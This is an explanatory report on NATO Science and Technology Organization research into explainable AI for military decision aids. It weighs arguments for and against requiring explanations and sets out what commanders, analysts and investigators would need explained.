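# Explainable AI for Military Decision Support in NATO Science and Technology Organization Research

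## How NATO came to study explanations for military decision aids

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into ways of telling people why an AI system produced a particular output. In military decision support, those people are commanders, planners and intelligence analysts. They use decision aids, which are software that classifies, predicts or recommends while a person keeps the decision. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) studies the subject through its Science and Technology Organization (STO), a research network that draws most of its scientists from the member nations. Since about 2018, researchers in STO groups and meetings have examined whether a decision aid needs to explain its outputs to the staff who use it, and how it could. Much of their published work consists of concept papers, demonstrations and workshop findings, so it matters who wrote a given document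 and on what basis.

### The STO and its publications

The STO works under the North Atlantic Council, NATO's chief political body, through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors, according to the *Annual report 2025* of the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE). CMRE is the STO's own laboratory, and customers fund its research. The work on explanations belongs to the other half of the STO, the Collaborative Programme of Work, in which nations and organisations pay for their own scientists' time. The programme brings together more than 5,000 scientists, engineers and researchers from universities, government laboratories and industry, according to NATO STO's *2024 Highlights*.

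Eight committees, most of them called panels, run the programme, and three matter most for this report. The Human Factors and Medicine Panel (HFM) studies how people perform, including how they work with machines. The Information Systems Technology Panel (IST) deals with data, software and networks. The System Analysis and Studies Panel (SAS) analyses operations and decisions. Each activity has a code, such as HFM-247, made of its panel's initials and a number.

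The main guide to these activities is a review from the office of NATO's Chief Scientist, who chairs the STO's board and advises NATO's leaders on science. In the review, published in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022) explain that a small exploratory team usually spends about a year finding out whether a subject deserves more work. If it does, a Research Task Group takes it up, normally for three years. Scientists join such a team as chair, active member or observer, according to *NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO)*, a newcomers' guide by the Belgian defence institute DIRS. Panels also hold symposia and specialists' meetings, which each draw over a hundred people for a few days, and smaller workshops for selected participants.

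These activities all produce documents under the NATO emblem, but the documents differ considerably in authority. A Research Task Group's report gives the agreed findings of people from several nations who worked on one subject for years. A symposium paper gives only the views of its named authors, who often come from a single national laboratory, and its acceptance for the programme does not mean the organisers endorse it. For many meetings the panel also appoints an evaluator, who attends the sessions, judges the papers and recommends further work. The resulting technical evaluation report is a good guide to what the meeting achieved, but it is the opinion of one expert (occasionally two or three) and contains no new data. The code on the cover helps to tell these documents apart, since "TR" marks a technical report and "MP" the proceedings of a meeting.

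None of these documents binds NATO. Granak and colleagues state at the front of their review that it does not represent the official position of NATO or any government. Agreement among nations is also distinct from experimental evidence, since a multinational group can endorse a concept that nobody has tested, and a paper by two authors from one country may contain a careful experiment.

### What a decision aid does for an analyst and for a commander

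An early example of an aid for analysts comes from the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs much of the alliance's computing. Intelligence analysts on a NATO mission had been reading reports and recording the "battlespace objects" in them, meaning the things of military interest that a report mentions. Street, Lenk and colleagues describe in *Lessons Learned from Initial Exploitation of Big Data and AI* how the agency automated part of this work. The team trained a model on classified reports paired with the objects analysts had already drawn from them, then ran it on other reports. The model gives the analyst a list of candidate objects to start from.

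Street and colleagues made modest claims for such tools. They wrote that in many uses, a correlation of over 70% between a model's output and human assessment counts as very good. They did not define the measure, but if it is a plain rate of agreement, up to three outputs in ten would differ from a human's answer. They also noted that hardly anyone measures how well the humans agree with each other, and that different analysts describe the same object in different ways, so a mismatch may not be the model's mistake. They concluded that machine learning should show people where to look, which they called "decision support, but not decision making". The paper is an agency's account of engineering lessons, with no accuracy figure for the battlespace tool and no tests of explanations.

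*Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, a paper from the same 2018 meeting, sorts commanders' decisions by level. At the operational level, a joint forces commander decides which military elements to assign to an operation. At the tactical level, the anti-air warfare commander of a naval task group decides which frigate should engage an incoming threat. An aid for the tactical decision might use the threat's track and each ship's position and remaining missiles to rank the frigates. The commander then accepts the top suggestion or chooses another ship.

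The analyst is better placed than the commander to catch a mistake. An analyst who doubts an extracted object can check the sentence it came from in the report, while the commander has no source text to check and must decide with a missile already approaching.

### Why a deep network's output is hard to check

The agency's battlespace tool used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple tests on the input, which a person can follow from top to bottom with patience, but following hundreds of trees at once is much harder.

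Deep neural networks, which do much of the work in current image and language software, are harder still. A network consists of layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b a constant and f a fixed function, typically something simple such as turning negative sums into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the final output matches the right answer on as many examples as possible. No programmer writes a rule such as "a long barrel means artillery", and usually no single weight stands for such a rule either. An inspector can read every number in the network and repeat the whole calculation by hand, and still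 not know whether the network recognised a tank by its gun or by the muddy field where tanks tended to stand in the training pictures.

A network can also be tested on examples it has not seen, without examining how it works inside. This gives an average error rate, but an officer cannot tell from that rate whether a particular output is wrong. The rate also holds only if the test examples resemble what the system meets in the field. Such testing is difficult for armed forces. Granak and colleagues report that labelled data for military uses of autonomy is scarce and that an adversary may deliberately feed false data into the system.

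They go further in their chapter on command and control, where they write that AI "remains a heuristic process with no current means to verify the output". Testing verifies average performance under the test conditions, so this claim is too strong if taken literally. But it is about right for a user facing a single output, which is why researchers turned to explanations.

### The terms

STO activities grow out of national research and have no approved common vocabulary, as Granak and colleagues warn. The same word can mean different things in two reports, so a few terms are worth defining.

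An *explanation* is information given to a person about why a system produced a particular output. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. A short decision tree is highly interpretable and needs little explanation. A deep network is very hard to follow, so software usually has to produce an explanation separately, and that explanation may not be accurate.

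*Reliance* is what a person does with the aid's output, such as accepting or rejecting it, as distinct from what the person says about the aid. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a correct one.

*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust in an aid and the aid's actual reliability, either overall or case by case. Suppose an analyst knows that an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100 but can't tell which outputs are wrong. Her trust is well calibrated overall, but not case by case. If she accepts 80 of the 100 outputs at random, she will on average accept 16 wrong ones and reject 16 right ones, making 32 errors. If she accepted everything, she would make 20. Knowing the aid's average reliability does not help her choose which outputs to reject. An explanation might, if it indicates that a particular output rests on something irrelevant.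 Experiments are needed to test whether explanations do this in practice.

### From the 2018 meeting to current use

The STO's recommendation that AI be explainable came from work on people who operate alongside machines, and only later became a concern of headquarters staff. Task group HFM-247 (2014–2018) studied human-autonomy teaming, in which people and partly self-directing systems share a task and adjust to each other. According to Granak and colleagues' summary, the group held that people and machines can make up for each other's weaknesses only if they understand one another, and that AI applications should therefore be explainable. This is the judgement of a multinational group, and the summary cites no comparison between teams with and without explanations.

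In May 2018 the IST panel held IST-160, a specialists' meeting in Bordeaux on big data and AI for military decision making. It brought together operational experts and scientists, and the paper by Street and colleagues was among those presented. In the review's account, participants concluded that AI gave high-quality support only within a narrow scope, and that code had become too large and complex for anyone to analyse formally. They wanted an operator or decision-maker to be able to step in. They recognised that stepping in takes time and may slow the reaction to a threat, but hoped that better interfaces would reduce the delay. Explanations involve the same trade-off, since reading them also takes time.

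Another reason for wanting explanations is accountability. Task group IST-144 (2016–2020), which worked on the automatic analysis of text, images and video, argued that decision-makers must be able to document why their system recommends a specific action based on its sensor inputs. The group expected this documentation to become more complex as the systems did, perhaps beyond what people can handle. A successor group, IST-169, studied how people can understand the algorithms. An explanation for the record may differ from one for the commander on watch because they have different readers.

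IST-173 (2018–2020), a second specialists' meeting, turned the themes of Bordeaux into a first research roadmap. Its participants wanted NATO to:

- teach military decision-makers about both the potential and the drawbacks of AI;
- build the roadmap into exercises and training;
- share labelled data and computing power among the member nations;
- do more research on how people and machines interact;
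- increase trust in AI.

The last item seems inconsistent with the first. An aid that errs in three cases out of ten does not deserve more trust in every case, and raising trust in it without making it more reliable would mostly produce over-reliance. The participants probably did not mean that, given their concern with drawbacks. But increasing trust is a different goal from calibrating it, and researchers who aim to increase trust can count a persuasive explanation as a success even when the output is wrong.

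Granak and colleagues' review of STO research from 2010 to 2021 appeared in August 2022. Its executive summary lists HFM-247's recommendation that AI applications be explainable as a key finding of STO work on people and machines. But its chapters on command and control, human-machine teams and sensor data fusion all list explainability as a research challenge still to be met. The Chief Scientist's office compiled the review, so it is a second-hand source for any single activity.

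The most recent addition is a report on meaningful human control, the ability of people to make timely, informed choices that influence an AI-based system. A task group of the Human Factors and Medicine Panel produced the report, and the STO released it on 14 January 2026 (GovConExec, *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, 2026).

Meanwhile, decision aids have gone into service. The Brussels Times reported in July 2026 that Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts NATO's operations, uses Maven Smart System NATO. This product of the US company Palantir combines data from many sources to support situational awareness, targeting and operational planning. It reached initial operating capability earlier in 2026 and is open to everyone in the command. NATO expects to extend it to the whole organisation, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*.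 NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, has also picked ten companies to develop AI software for planning and conducting operations. Each receives €100,000, and demonstrations are due by December 2026.

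## Deciding whether a decision aid must explain itself

Explanations take money to build and time to read, so anyone specifying a decision aid should first decide what its explanations would be for. A user may want to check an output before acting on it, someone may have to answer for the decision afterwards, or engineers may want to find faults before the aid enters service. The readers and deadlines differ for each purpose, and an explanation that serves one can be useless for another.

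### Checking, answering and fault-finding

An analyst using an aid that labels vehicles in aerial photographs might have a minute to decide whether to pass on the label "artillery". An explanation helps her only if it looks noticeably different when the label is wrong. If the software highlights a long thin shape every time, it doesn't help her judge the label, however clear she finds the picture. Such an explanation works if it leads users to reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones.

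Now suppose the label was wrong and a strike destroyed farm machinery. Months later, an investigating officer wants to know which photograph the aid processed, which version of the model was running, what the screen showed and what the analyst did about it. The answers must be accurate, even if they take time to produce. A plausible explanation generated afterwards is no good as evidence, so the aid has to store these details at the time. Task group IST-144 seems to have had this purpose in mind when it wanted decision-makers to document why their systems recommend an action. The officer will ultimately look to a person for accountability, because humans bear it and AI systems do not, according to a handbook from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC).

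Engineers need much less from an explanation than an analyst with one minute does, because they have time to test it. If the software highlights mud instead of the vehicle, they can photograph the same vehicles on asphalt and see whether the labels change. A rough explanation is good enough for them if following it up reveals real faults often enough to justify the effort.

### The argument from meaningful human control

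STO groups have mostly approached the question through meaningful human control, an idea they developed in an exploratory team (HFM-ET-178), a workshop (HFM-322) and a Research Task Group (HFM-330). *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes this work in detail. The paper was written in 2024, when the task group's report was still a draft. It is a conceptual overview without experiments and does not represent British policy.

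The starting point was an earlier paper by Boardman and Butcher on how to keep human control over AI-enabled systems and why that is difficult. As Boardman and McNeish summarise it, armed forces want control for two connected reasons: to meet their legal and ethical obligations, and to make the system perform well. Boardman and Butcher's description of control as timely, informed choice therefore includes achieving the best possible operational outcomes. HFM-330 later adopted a similar working description that also includes preventing undesired effects, immediate or future.

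The exploratory team broke control down into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change what the system does, either at the time or by setting limits beforehand;
- enough time to take in information, decide and intervene;
- an accurate enough understanding of the situation;
- enough understanding of the system, including the quality of its information and the rationale of its recommendations;
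- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

The case for explanations follows from the fifth item. A person controls an aid only if her choices are informed, and she can't make an informed choice about a recommendation if she has no idea why the aid made it. This argument is reasonable but limited, because the dimension requires "sufficient" understanding, and for some decisions a well-trained user may have enough without seeing reasons for the particular output. Reading an explanation also takes time, which is itself a dimension of control, so an explanation that takes forty seconds to read can reduce control if the user has only a minute.

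HFM-330 also drafted example requirements for project specifications, with bracketed blanks for measurable values. One says that a system shall provide the information a trained person needs for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the system's state. The dimension's definition also covers the rationale for the system's recommendations, but the requirement omits it. A contractor could arguably meet this requirement with a good status display and no explanations. A project that wants reasons for individual outputs would have to ask for them explicitly and say how it will test them.

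The task group's final report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), distinguishes real-time control from control exercised beforehand, and individual control from shared control. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group treats meaningful human control as part of a complex socio-technical system, which includes the software and the people, procedures and organisations around it. The group proposes 17 candidate methods and a bowtie model. A related handbook chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, starts such a model with one person working with one machine and extends it to the surrounding organisations and societies. It connects control with ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. One practical use of these connections is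 to check whether the person who will be responsible for the result can also influence it.

Boardman and McNeish list ten approaches to securing human control, including regulation, testing, the choice of training data, operating procedures, staff training and ways of reporting mistakes. Explainable AI is only part of one approach, the design of functions and user interfaces, which also includes human-machine interaction and trustworthy AI. In their examples of oversight, engineers analyse before deployment how the system might fail, commanders receive legal and policy advice during operations, and reviewers study the system's behaviour afterwards. On this view, a project might get more control for its money from better training than from explanations on the user's screen.

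The strongest point in the STO argument may be its warning about nominal control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, without giving her enough time, understanding or power to affect the result. She then serves as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system she could not really influence. An explanation can prevent this if it helps her catch mistakes. But it can also make matters worse, because if the record shows that she saw the reasons and pressed "accept", an inquiry may hold her responsible even though nobody could have judged those reasons in the time available.

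HFM-330's findings carry weight because they come from a multinational group that worked for four years, with members from countries including the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden. But they don't show how much control an explanation adds. According to NATO's executive summary of HFM-377, an STO symposium on human control in information warfare, robust ways to measure control were still needed.

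NATO policy also leaves open whether a decision aid must explain itself. The alliance issued its Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The 2021 principle of explainability and traceability calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. It also covers verification and validation by NATO or individual nations. It does not specify who must be able to understand the application, or require reasons for each output. A nation could plausibly meet it with thorough documentation, tests and logs, which mainly serve engineers and investigators. A separate principle requires clear human responsibility.

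### The case against requiring explanations

The philosopher Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are valuable to the people who design and repair military AI but much less so to those who use it in combat. He limits the question to systems whose workings people cannot trace, since many autonomous weapons contain no AI and many others contain AI simple enough to follow. He assumes that armed forces act in good faith, test these systems thoroughly and set targeting rules cautiously, and that the systems do not keep learning once they are in the field.

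Wood's central premise is that users need to predict when a system will work, and can do so without knowing why. He compares an opaque system to a combat dog, whose handler can't read its mind but has trained with it long enough to know when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood can also sort his own dog's sniffing into six kinds. He could describe the signs to a stranger, such as faster sniffing when food is near, but the stranger would not know the dog's normal speed.

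The argument also rests on the premise that an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the subtle factors behind an output, while a complete one will overload the reader. Commanders may also take the presence of explanations as a sign that anyone with general training can operate the system. They may then treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment and neglect the long joint training that Wood thinks matters most.

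Wood's historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, not to the system's opacity. This seems a fair warning against treating explanations as a cure for every mistake. But a single case can't show how often explanations would help, and this crew did need some way to discover that its identification was wrong.

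Wood writes mainly about weapons, and parts of his argument do not apply to decision aids. He is right that nobody can read an explanation while a weapon operates unsupervised, but a decision aid always has a user. His comparison with dog handlers is also weaker in a headquarters, because staff officers change posts and engineers may replace the model with a retrained version that makes different mistakes. Familiarity with the old version could then mislead users. His objection is strongest for a stable system with a dedicated crew that has watched it perform many times.

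Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020), researchers at two US Army organisations and the University of Massachusetts, raise a different objection in *Cybertrust*. They assume that an AI system is right more often than a person with the same time and resources, and argue that a person who disagrees with the system should therefore, on average, do what it recommends. They add that some useful computations are too complex for people to grasp, and that some of the best results come from strategies no person would have chosen, as in game-playing programs. Requiring explanations might therefore confine AI to human ways of reasoning.

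Their alternative is to let users test a recommendation. The user changes an input and watches what happens to the output. In their example of an aid that recommends cars, a buyer could vary the income figure to see whether the system gives it a sensible amount of influence. The aid should also state its confidence and show the trade-offs between options, for instance with a weighted sum:

total value = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

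Each s is an option's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's importance. Suppose route A scores 8 for speed and 4 for safety, while route B scores 5 and 8. With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for safety, A scores higher, 6.4 to 6.2. With equal weights, B scores higher, 6.5 to 6.0. The commander can see from this that the recommendation depends on a small difference in priorities, but not whether the safety scores came from an outdated map.

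The disagreement is partly about what "explanation" means. Showing how an output changes with its inputs tells the user something about why the system produced it, so it counts as an explanation under the definition used here. Kott and colleagues reject the narrower demand that a system describe its inner workings in human terms. They published an opinion article and did not test whether adjustable inputs lead to better decisions.

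### Average reliability and the single case

Both objections rely on knowledge of how a system usually performs. Wood wants users to acquire it through training, and Kott and colleagues take the system's superior accuracy as given. The natural reply is that a user who knows the average still can't tell which cases the system will get wrong, like the analyst whose aid is right in 80 cases out of 100. Wood accepts that even a responsibly developed system, though generally predictable, can act unpredictably.

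An invented example shows how misleading an average can be. Suppose an air-defence aid assesses 1,000 aircraft, of which 50 are hostile. The aid classifies 90% of each group correctly, an officer working alone classifies 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 260 aircraft, and the aid will be right on 180 of those. On these totals alone, the advice to follow the aid looks sound.

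But in 85 of the disagreements, the aid warns of an attack and the officer doubts it. Nine of these aircraft are hostile (50 × 0.9 × 0.2) and 76 are harmless (950 × 0.1 × 0.8), so an officer who always deferred to the aid would treat 76 harmless aircraft as threats in order to catch nine attackers. The aid's advantage comes almost entirely from the opposite kind of disagreement, where it correctly clears an aircraft that the officer suspects. Missing an attacker and treating a harmless aircraft as a threat also have different consequences, which a plain accuracy figure does not reflect.

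More detailed testing would solve part of this problem without explanations. Testers can report how often warnings are correct, separately from overall accuracy, and break the figures down by weather, region or type of aircraft. Eventually, though, they run out of examples, and the user still has to judge one aircraft with its own combination of features. She may also have information that the aid lacks. Kott and colleagues describe a system that responds to a cyberattack by recommending that staff shut down an application, without taking into account that a mission depends on it. Operators who know about the mission should overrule the system, however good its record.

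This reply establishes that users need evidence about individual cases, but not that an explanation will supply it. A second photograph may help the analyst more than an explanation would, and an explanation that misrepresents the model could lead her to accept a mistake. Trials are needed to determine whether explanations improve such decisions in practice.

### Four questions for a specification

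The arguments on both sides lead to four questions about each decision the aid will support. These questions are a way to organise the arguments, not an official STO procedure.

1. How much time does the user have between the output and the deadline for acting? If she can't read an explanation and still act on it, the effort should go into training, testing and limits set in advance.
2. Can the act be undone? If a mistake is cheap to reverse, good average reliability and some monitoring may be enough. If it isn't, a check on the individual case is worth much more.
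3. Can the user verify the output by other means in the time available? An analyst who can open the report from which an aid extracted an object needs a link to the sentence more than an account of the model.
4. Who must answer for the decision, and to whom? If there could be an inquiry, the aid needs to keep a faithful record, even when nobody has time to read an explanation at the moment of decision.

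If an air-defence aid on a frigate warns of a hostile aircraft and the commander has two minutes to respond, she has time for only a very short explanation. A missile launch is practically irreversible, and holding fire may be too if the warning is right. She can consult other sources, such as another ship's radar, a radio call to the pilot or the transponder signal that civil aircraft broadcast. The most useful explanation would therefore state the two or three observations behind the warning in a form she can compare with those sources. If the aid relied on a missing transponder signal and a nearby ship is receiving one, she has reason to doubt the warning. The software should also store the sensor data, the warning and her response for any later inquiry.

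An operator who has eight seconds to decide instead of two minutes has no time to read an explanation. Boardman and McNeish give point defence, the last layer of protection against incoming missiles, as a case where the required speed may rule out real-time supervision. People then control the system in advance by limiting the area and period in which it operates and the actions it may take, and by setting conditions under which it must stop. The officer who sets these limits is the one who needs explanations, and needs them during testing and rehearsal, when there is still time to change the settings.

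The answers are different for a planning task that lasts a week. Suppose a headquarters uses an aid to rank three courses of action for moving a brigade. The staff have plenty of time to read, and they can easily change the plan until the units start to move. They can also check much of the aid's work themselves by recalculating fuel needs, checking road capacity or playing through the enemy's likely responses. But they can't look up the correct answer, because nobody knows what the enemy will do. The explanation should therefore focus on the assumptions and priorities behind the ranking, and the staff should be able to alter them in the way Kott and colleagues propose.

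The commander who approves the plan will have to defend it to a superior, and can't do that just by saying the software ranked it first. For this task it is reasonable to require a written explanation from the aid and to keep it with the rejected options. If the aid can't provide one, planners can still use it to generate candidate plans and then compare the plans themselves.

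## Finding out what commanders and analysts need explained

Developers who want a decision aid to explain itself must find out what the explanations should contain. Researchers have asked users about this less often than the phrase "user needs" suggests. Some of the needs in the literature come from interviews with serving analysts or from simulated missions, while others come from scenarios the researchers wrote or from earlier publications. Anyone writing a specification should know where each need came from, because an assumed need may be one that no user has.

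### Learning from users

Asking people directly what they want explained has limited use, because most find it hard to say what they would need from software they have never used, and few will turn down an explanation. Researchers therefore often ask people about their work instead. In a cognitive task analysis interview, an expert goes back over a piece of real work and describes what she noticed at each stage, which options she considered and why she chose one.

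*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), a British study, used such interviews with seven analysts in Defence Intelligence. The results exclude one because that analyst's role was significantly different, leaving six of similar seniority. Six interviews can show in detail how an analyst reasons, but they are too few to show how many others reason the same way.

The STO itself consulted intelligence staff through SAS-157, a multinational Research Task Group on automation in the intelligence cycle, the sequence in which staff set questions, collect information, process it and pass on the results. According to the abstract of the group's report, *Automation in the Intelligence Cycle*, in NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work Technical Reports 2023* (2024), the members built a chart called "the Map", which plots AI and automation techniques against the parts of the cycle.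 They tested and improved it in sessions with experts from several national intelligence services. Each participating member also demonstrated a technique on a specific intelligence task, which the group called a field experiment, and the group used the results to improve the Map.

The experts in these sessions judged where automation fits, which comes before the question of what it should explain. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or list any requests for explanations. The Map could still help in specifying explanations, because an analyst probably needs different ones from software that sorts incoming reports than from software that proposes a conclusion.

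The Swedish master's thesis *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators* (Bung Tidblom and Jansson, 2021) looked in more detail at a single group, the crews of airborne early-warning aircraft, who use radar and other sensors to build a picture of air and sea traffic. The two students worked with operators and engineers at Saab, the Swedish defence company. They concentrated on the surveillance operator, who manages the sensors and identifies targets, and the fighter controller, who guides fighter jets. Their methods included interviews, a simulated operation, a breakdown of both jobs into tasks and an evaluation of their own design ideas.

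The students found seven categories of difficulty for the fighter controller and six for the surveillance operator, all related to keeping track of the situation. They then designed four concepts for each role. The most promising were a talk-translation tool, a timeline, a tool that recognises formations and one that detects abnormal behaviour. This part of the thesis draws on the users to address when AI could help. The students also wrote guidelines for how to design the AI, based on published research and on affinity diagrams, in which a researcher sorts notes into related groups. They tested the guidelines by applying them to their own concepts. Any advice on explanations in the guidelines therefore rests at least partly on other people's studies, and has weaker support from operators than the list of difficulties does.

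Hierarchical task analysis can uncover needs that no operator mentions. The researcher divides a goal into smaller and smaller steps and notes what information each step requires and what can go wrong. One step is deciding whether a radar contact is real. The display shows target data from the radar as dots, called plots, and software combines the plots it attributes to one target into a track with an estimated position and speed. The software also has to tell targets from terrain, waves and birds, so an operator who doubts a track would want to see the plots behind it.

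Users' mistakes can also reveal what needs explaining. *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) describes an earlier road traffic experiment by Morar and Baber. Participants read a chart of traffic at a motorway ramp, chose whether to change the flow of cars, and compared their choice with a computer's suggestion, which was sometimes wrong. A common mistake was failing to notice that the computer had got the ramp wrong. The 2022 paper describes such checking as especially difficult when the computer is right more than 80% of the time but not always, because every suggestion then needs close scrutiny. Hardly anyone would ask in an interview for an explanation of which ramp the computer means. But a military aid could cause the same confusion between two neighbouring tracks or two villages with similar names, so its explanations should probably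 start by identifying the object.

Evidence about senior people is scarcer. The best comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a British study by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The study examined how national security decision-makers treat intelligence that AI helped to produce.

### Needs that researchers supplied themselves

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) presents three short scenarios, or vignettes, about coalitions. In the first, partners share sensors and software. In the second, human staff work with an unmanned headquarters of "virtual staff officers" in a more dangerous area further forward. In the third, set in a dense city, forces add their own sensors to civilian cameras. Preece and Cerutti worked with co-authors from IBM and the US Army Research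 Laboratory. The laboratory and the British defence ministry paid for the research, which is not STO work.

The authors conclude that people will need explanations especially when they have no technical training and must use unfamiliar local sensors. This is plausible, but the authors do not report basing their vignettes on interviews or workshops. They assumed who the users would be and what they would need, drawing on US Army doctrine and their own earlier research.

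The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British centre partly funded by the security and intelligence agencies, ran a project on explanation in intelligence analysis in 2019–2020. It aimed to produce use cases of how communication between people and AI breaks down and how they can repair it. The resulting report, *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2021), treats explanation as the process by which two parties establish and maintain common ground, meaning enough shared understanding for the conversation to continue. CREST's executive summary gives five guidelines: an explanation should include relevant causes, include relevant features, suit its audience, be interactive and, where necessary, help the recipient act. These are good advice on how people explain things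 to one another, but the summary derives them from the report's theoretical framework, and they are not a list of what analysts asked for.

In *Trusting machine intelligence*, a Norwegian study of military operations, Mayer (2023) draws on existing research about trust and automation rather than new testimony from commanders. He examines three categories of application: data integration and analysis, autonomous systems, and decision support. The problems of calibrating trust differ between them, as do the consequences of getting it wrong, which gives reason to expect different needs. A project should therefore be careful about applying a list of needs from drones to planning software.

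Maathuis, a Dutch researcher, also works from the literature in *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations*. She wants to make AI understandable to the people who choose targets and weapons in cyber operations. Her paper is more specific about who those people are and what they might ask, but it too is a proposal by a single author from one country.

Assumed needs may be correct, but they are best treated as a draft to check with users, especially since needs often differ from one office to another. In consultations for an earlier Turing Institute study, summarised in UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, researchers found that how analysts handle a model's output depends heavily on their context. They advised anyone introducing such software to learn about the analysts' real working environment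 first.

### Six questions about one output

Preece and Cerutti give an example that helps sort out what a user might ask. Software monitoring the cameras in a public marketplace reports violent activity. It then fetches sound recordings from the same place, which contain rhythmic chanting, and together the sound and pictures suggest a harmless dance specific to the region. In the version they consider, recognising the dance takes local knowledge, so the software passes the case to an experienced person.

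An officer who had only the first alert could ask six questions about it. The answers here are illustrations:

- **Why this?** Several people swung their arms quickly in the north corner of the market, in a certain ten seconds of the video.
- **Why not that?** The software compared the movements with those of a crowd in panic, but had no category for dancing.
- **How sure?** It gave violence a probability of 70%.
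- **On what data?** It used one camera and no sound, and its training videos came from another country.
- **What would change the answer?** Rhythmic chanting on a sound recording would make violence much less likely.
- **When does it fail?** In tests it raised many false alerts during festivals.

The first two questions and the last correspond to questions on Maathuis's list, which also includes how to correct errors. Another reason to ask about data, according to the CREST guide *AI and Senior Managers* (2021), is that a model built on data from one period may not produce relevant outputs later. *AI and System Developers* (2021), from the same series, suggests that the fifth question could help to evaluate a model. Kott and colleagues similarly proposed letting users vary an input.

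"Why this?" is the hardest of the six to specify because it can be answered at several depths. CREST distinguishes three levels of relevance. A *cluster* is a group of features that typically occur together, such as fast arm movements and people crowding into one spot. A *belief* is a reason why they occur together, such as a fight. A *policy* justifies the belief and connects it with an action, such as sending a patrol. In the marketplace, the software identified the cluster correctly but attached the wrong belief to it. An explanation that only highlighted the moving arms would have described the video accurately, but the officer could still have sent the patrol.

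Baber, McCormick and Apperly make a similar complaint about a display of alerts in financial trading. The display shows the features behind an alert, but the trader can't examine or question the belief that connects them. They distinguish between *aligning*, where the explainer draws attention to certain features or gives the reasons for choosing them, and *challenging*, where the other person disputes the features or proposes a different meaning. They find that research on explainable AI has paid less attention to challenging. Challenging matters more for the officer in the marketplace example, since she needs a way to ask whether this could be a dance.

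In *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves*, Baber adds that an explanation should cover the consequences of a decision. Many decision aids may be unable to do this. Activity-recognition software, for example, has no information about how the traders would react to a patrol, and an officer would be right to distrust any prediction it made about this.

### Who needs which answers

Preece and Cerutti use a list of six kinds of people who receive explanations: those who create a system, those who operate it, those who make decisions based on its outputs, those affected by the decisions, those whose personal data was used to train it, and those who examine it, such as auditors. The list usefully includes some people who have an interest in an explanation but never see the screen. But it doesn't distinguish between the jobs in a headquarters. For example, a planner and a commander both make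 decisions based on outputs, but they have very different amounts of time.

The following table divides the questions by military role. The last column shows how well the evidence supports each row.

| Role | Main questions | A useful answer | Where the need comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | On what data? Why not that? | Links to the source material; evidence for and against rival hypotheses | Conceptual work by Baber and colleagues |
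| Planner | What would change the answer? Why not that? | Assumptions the planner can alter; reasons why other options ranked lower | Inference from the planning task |
| Commander | How sure? When does it fail? | The main assumptions, the risk if they are wrong, and the conditions in which nobody has tested the aid | Partly the decision-makers in the study by CETaS |
| Legal adviser | Why this? On what data? | The people and objects counted in an estimate of harm, and what the estimate leaves out | Maathuis's use of the literature, and inference |
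| Later investigator | Any of the six, as of the time of the decision | Stored inputs, model version, output and the user's response | The framework of Preece and Cerutti, and inference |

Baber, McCormick and Apperly take a case from an exercise for intelligence analysts that illustrates the analyst's row. Reports mention boxes that travel by yacht and by van. One item describes the contents as machine parts, another as electricals, and a third mentions shoeboxes of white powder. If an aid suggested that all three refer to the same smuggled drugs, the analyst would want to read each statement herself, consider the rival hypothesis that some of the boxes really contain machine parts, and know what evidence could settle the question, such as a forensic report on a recovered box.

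The same case shows how much an explanation can depend on what the reader already knows. Readers can follow the connection between the reports only if they know that a certain warehouse is in Leeds, that a road connects Leeds with Exmouth, and that Exmouth is across the sea from the French port of Roscoff. A one-line explanation might be enough for a British analyst, while a colleague from another NATO country might need a map.

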